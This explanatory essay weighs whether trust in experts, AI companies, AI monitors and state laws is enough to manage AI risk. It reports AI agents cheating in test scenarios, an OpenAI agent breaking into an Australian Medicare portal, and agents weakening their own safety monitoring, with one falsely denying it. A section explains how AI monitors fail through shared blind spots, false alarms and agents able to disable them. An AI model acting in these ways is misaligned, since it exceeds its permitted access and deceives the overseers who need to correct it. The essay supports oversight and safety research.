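A good system for reporting AI incidents would be one reason to leave the danger to the people whose job it is to handle it. Many people already do, assuming that the experts aren't worried, that no company would sell something it can't control, that well-behaved AI will catch AI that misbehaves, or that the law will deal with the rest. Trusting others is often sensible, since nobody can inspect every bridge they cross. But that trust is sensible because engineers inspect the bridges, so whether it is sensible for AI depends largely on what experts, companies and governments are doing.

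### Are most experts unworried?

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to have opposite results. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or job losses (7.1%).

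*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is also 5% and their mean 16.2%.

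The two findings are compatible because the questions were different. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team put 4.0% of answers under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI and 1.0% under human disempowerment. An answer could count under up to three headings, so the four headings together cover between 4.0% and 10.4% of answers. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story".

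Only 1.4% of the experts in the UCL survey said that nothing worried them, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Most of them, 87%, thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, but a person can think that and still take disaster seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

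AI Impacts wrote three versions of its extinction question and gave each researcher one of them at random.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

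Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the question about loss of control produced the highest estimates. Naming a cause probably made it easier to imagine, as in YouGov's polls of the public, so the difference between 5% and 10% means very little.

Critics have larger complaints about the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he also objected to questions that told people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The question about good and bad outcomes did include that assumption, but the three in the table didn't, and they produced similar medians. Another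 researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. His complaint is fair, and Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes that she can't tell how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who worry about existential risk. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, they could have inflated the result. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI had the same median, 5%. That is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the figure, though it can't rule out every bias, because 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take part.

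The UCL survey has a worse version of the same problem. The team used responses from 4,260 of the 99,516 people it invited, or about 4%. (O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.) The main question also doesn't show how seriously people took any danger other than the one they named.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because this treats them as if they could see the future. Researchers' forecasting record supports the objection. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Three years later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of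 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the work, so this is an imperfect test, but the forecast still looks far too slow. Forecasts this poor should not reassure people who rely on experts to tell them when to worry.

In a separate study cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Perhaps some researchers also typed 5% when they meant "very unlikely". Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would more naturally have typed 0 or 1.

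Professional habit may also keep researchers quiet. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic who attended a safety event that October, says the AI winters left university researchers wary of speculating about the future. It adds that some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Experts who look calm may therefore not be acting on what they believe.

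Both surveys are also old. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For a smaller AI disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts' median estimate was 62% and the public's was 35%, so members of the public who adopted the experts' view on that question would become more worried.

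More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions in the two surveys were too different to measure how opinion changed. Some individuals have become much blunter, though. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

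Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that data don't support such figures. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to an expert who says the risk is zero. Anyone reassured by experts also can't ignore them when they sound alarmed. Citing experts may not persuade many people, as AI Impacts' poll of the public suggested, but their views are still evidence. Experts disagree widely, but their views point to a risk of a few per cent or more, well above the 0.1% given earlier as an example of a risk small enough to ignore.

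### Would companies sell what they can't control?

A company whose AI misbehaves can lose customers, face lawsuits and ruin its reputation. Some people argue that companies therefore won't sell AI they can't control.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some developers have made their products much better behaved than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. These are some of the results:

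| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's result shows that a developer can make cheating rare, at least in these tests. Customers should want that, because a programming agent that fakes its results is a bad purchase. But the last two models reached the market even though they cheated in more than half of the runs. Google made both a fairly honest model and the least honest one, so buyers can't tell much about a particular product from the company's name.

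Even a low rate of cheating matters for a system that works all day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, independently, the chance that it cheated at least once in 100 tasks would be about 55% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Ordinary work may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so the true rate could be much lower. It could also be higher if the model cheats less when it recognises a test.

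AI systems have also cheated outside tests, and some have done worse. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

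The nineteen cases refute the simple claim that companies sell only what they can fully control. They don't give a failure rate, because the total number of tasks is unknown. They also don't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, since a company that published nothing would look better. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them.

One reason a profitable company might take such risks is that outsiders bear much of the cost. Suppose a company can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the world would be better off if the company waited. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss is only $200 million. Early release therefore gains the company $300 million on average, so even well-meaning, competent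 people might choose it.

Executives would die in a human extinction along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to avoid one. But that reason helps only if they believe the danger is real, and the most optimistic developer is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five companies build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one releases it.

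Competition gives companies more reason not to wait. A company that delays may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and if the rival releases a similar system anyway, the delay removes only part of the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

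Others are harsher. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself. An angry former employee and a campaign group aren't neutral, but the companies' own senior scientists also say that the world lacks the means to slow down together, and they have no obvious reason to make that up.

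Legal liability can partly correct the incentive. If the company in the example had to insure itself against the whole $100 billion, a fair premium for the extra risk would be $1 billion, which is more than it would earn by releasing early, so it would wait. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect its precautions. However, victims may struggle to prove which system harmed them, and no insurer could pay for a disaster that destroyed the economy. Liability works best for serious accidents that are still small enough for someone to pay for.

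Concern for reputation makes companies more careful only if buyers find out about failures and can go elsewhere. Public tests like Gray Swan's help with both. Reputation does less to protect people who aren't customers, such as the Australians whose data a Medicare portal holds. It can also encourage companies to hide incidents, if newspapers write about the companies that publish theirs and ignore the ones that don't. Requiring every company to report incidents removes the advantage of hiding them.

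### Can good AI keep bad AI in check?

If companies can't make every AI system behave as intended, perhaps they can use other systems to catch the ones that don't. In a simple arrangement, one model works as an agent and a second reads its commands and scores how suspicious each one looks. When a score is high enough, software blocks the command and alerts a person. The monitor can read far more than any human could, and repetitive work doesn't make it less careful.

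Developers increasingly have to use AI to oversee AI. At Anthropic, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). The report also quotes Dawn Song, who helps lead AI research at Meta, as saying that people now need AI to monitor AI agents' work because human ability alone isn't enough.

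Checking work is often easier than doing it. A monitor can notice that an agent has deleted a program's tests even if it couldn't write the program itself, so it can be a weaker model that people have more reason to trust. But a weak monitor may not understand what a much stronger agent is doing, and a strong one may share the agent's faults.

Shared faults greatly reduce the value of a second check. Suppose that two monitors each miss 5% of an agent's harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose that neither monitor can recognise 2% of harmful actions, because developers trained both on similar text with similar methods. Each still misses 5% overall, but both now miss about 2.1%, roughly eight times as many, even if their other misses are independent. Adding more monitors of the same type would never bring the figure below 2%.

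A monitor should share fewer mistakes with the system it checks if the two have different developers, training data and training methods. Ordinary software should also help, because it can enforce a fixed rule whatever an agent says, such as a ban on moving more than $1,000. Without these measures, a company relies on a monitor to catch mistakes that the monitor would make too. A monitor may also have learned in training to do whatever earns a high score, like the versions of o3 that followed their grader, and it could then approve work that only looks good.

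False alarms are another difficulty. If an agent took a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that caught nine of the ten but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would give people about 10,000 alerts a day to review. Fewer than one in a thousand would be real. Raising the threshold for an alert would make the number manageable but let more harmful actions through.

The monitor also has to be beyond the agent's control, because monitoring that an agent can switch off gives little protection, whatever the agent's motives. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing it. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying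 explanation.

In a broader version of this idea, the world's helpful AI systems outnumber and defeat the harmful ones. That could happen, since defenders include large companies and governments with a lot of computing power, but expert forecasts about cybercrime don't support counting on it. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Those who predicted high losses thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, because defenders have to protect old software and fallible people. These forecasts don't mean defence is hopeless, and losing money to fraud is much less serious than a catastrophe.

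### What three state laws require

Many US laws already apply to AI. Fraud is illegal even when a chatbot writes the emails, and victims can sue over defective products. Three states have added laws aimed at the most advanced models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
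| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the document is more than publicity. The law also shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Without audits, each company is the main judge of whether it has kept its promises.

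These laws leave a lot uncovered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous model can avoid them. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Companies write their own frameworks, so a cautious company can bind itself to more than a careless one.

SB 53's definitions are also narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at the Australian portal would probably not qualify because its direct effects were minor, even though people would want to hear about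 such a warning early.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI, with recent annualised revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits may well deter it more than the fine.

Governments can do more than this when they want to. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after their release. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030, which offers some hope but no guarantee.

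In September, Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported on a paper in which AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act before AI takes over AI research. According to 정, the paper, which has 22 authors, calls for companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated, for regulators to station inspectors inside the companies, and for a way to reduce or pause the work if it fails safety standards. The three state laws provide for neither resident inspectors nor a pause. Some heads of AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, Ortutay and Sanders report, but President Trump has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China.

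### When is it reasonable to leave it to others?

Airline passengers are a good example of reasonable trust. They know almost nothing about jet engines, and airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is very safe. The crew share the passengers' risk. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, so every airline learns from them, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. Passengers can rely on these safeguards without understanding them because decades of safe flights show that they work.

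It is reasonable to trust AI companies with safety to the extent that failures are common enough for people to notice and easy enough to correct. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday, for example, can sensibly leave its safety to the developer. But for rare disasters, there is no record of failures that people have noticed and corrected. Outsiders can't yet check most of what happens inside the laboratories, and nobody has shown that a regulator could stop several companies at once.

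Deferring to others also fails if everyone does it. A legislator may assume that the companies' engineers understand the danger, while the engineers wait for a law that lets them slow down without losing to a rival. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some signs that researchers consider themselves responsible for the research and society responsible for how people use it, although two-thirds of them agreed that those who create AI systems should answer for their effects.

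A busy person can still leave work on AI safety to specialists, since she has other duties and they would do it better. That doesn't make the problem small, and relying on specialists means listening to what they report. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers said that society should give safety research a higher priority than it had. If she trusts them, she has a reason to support funding it.
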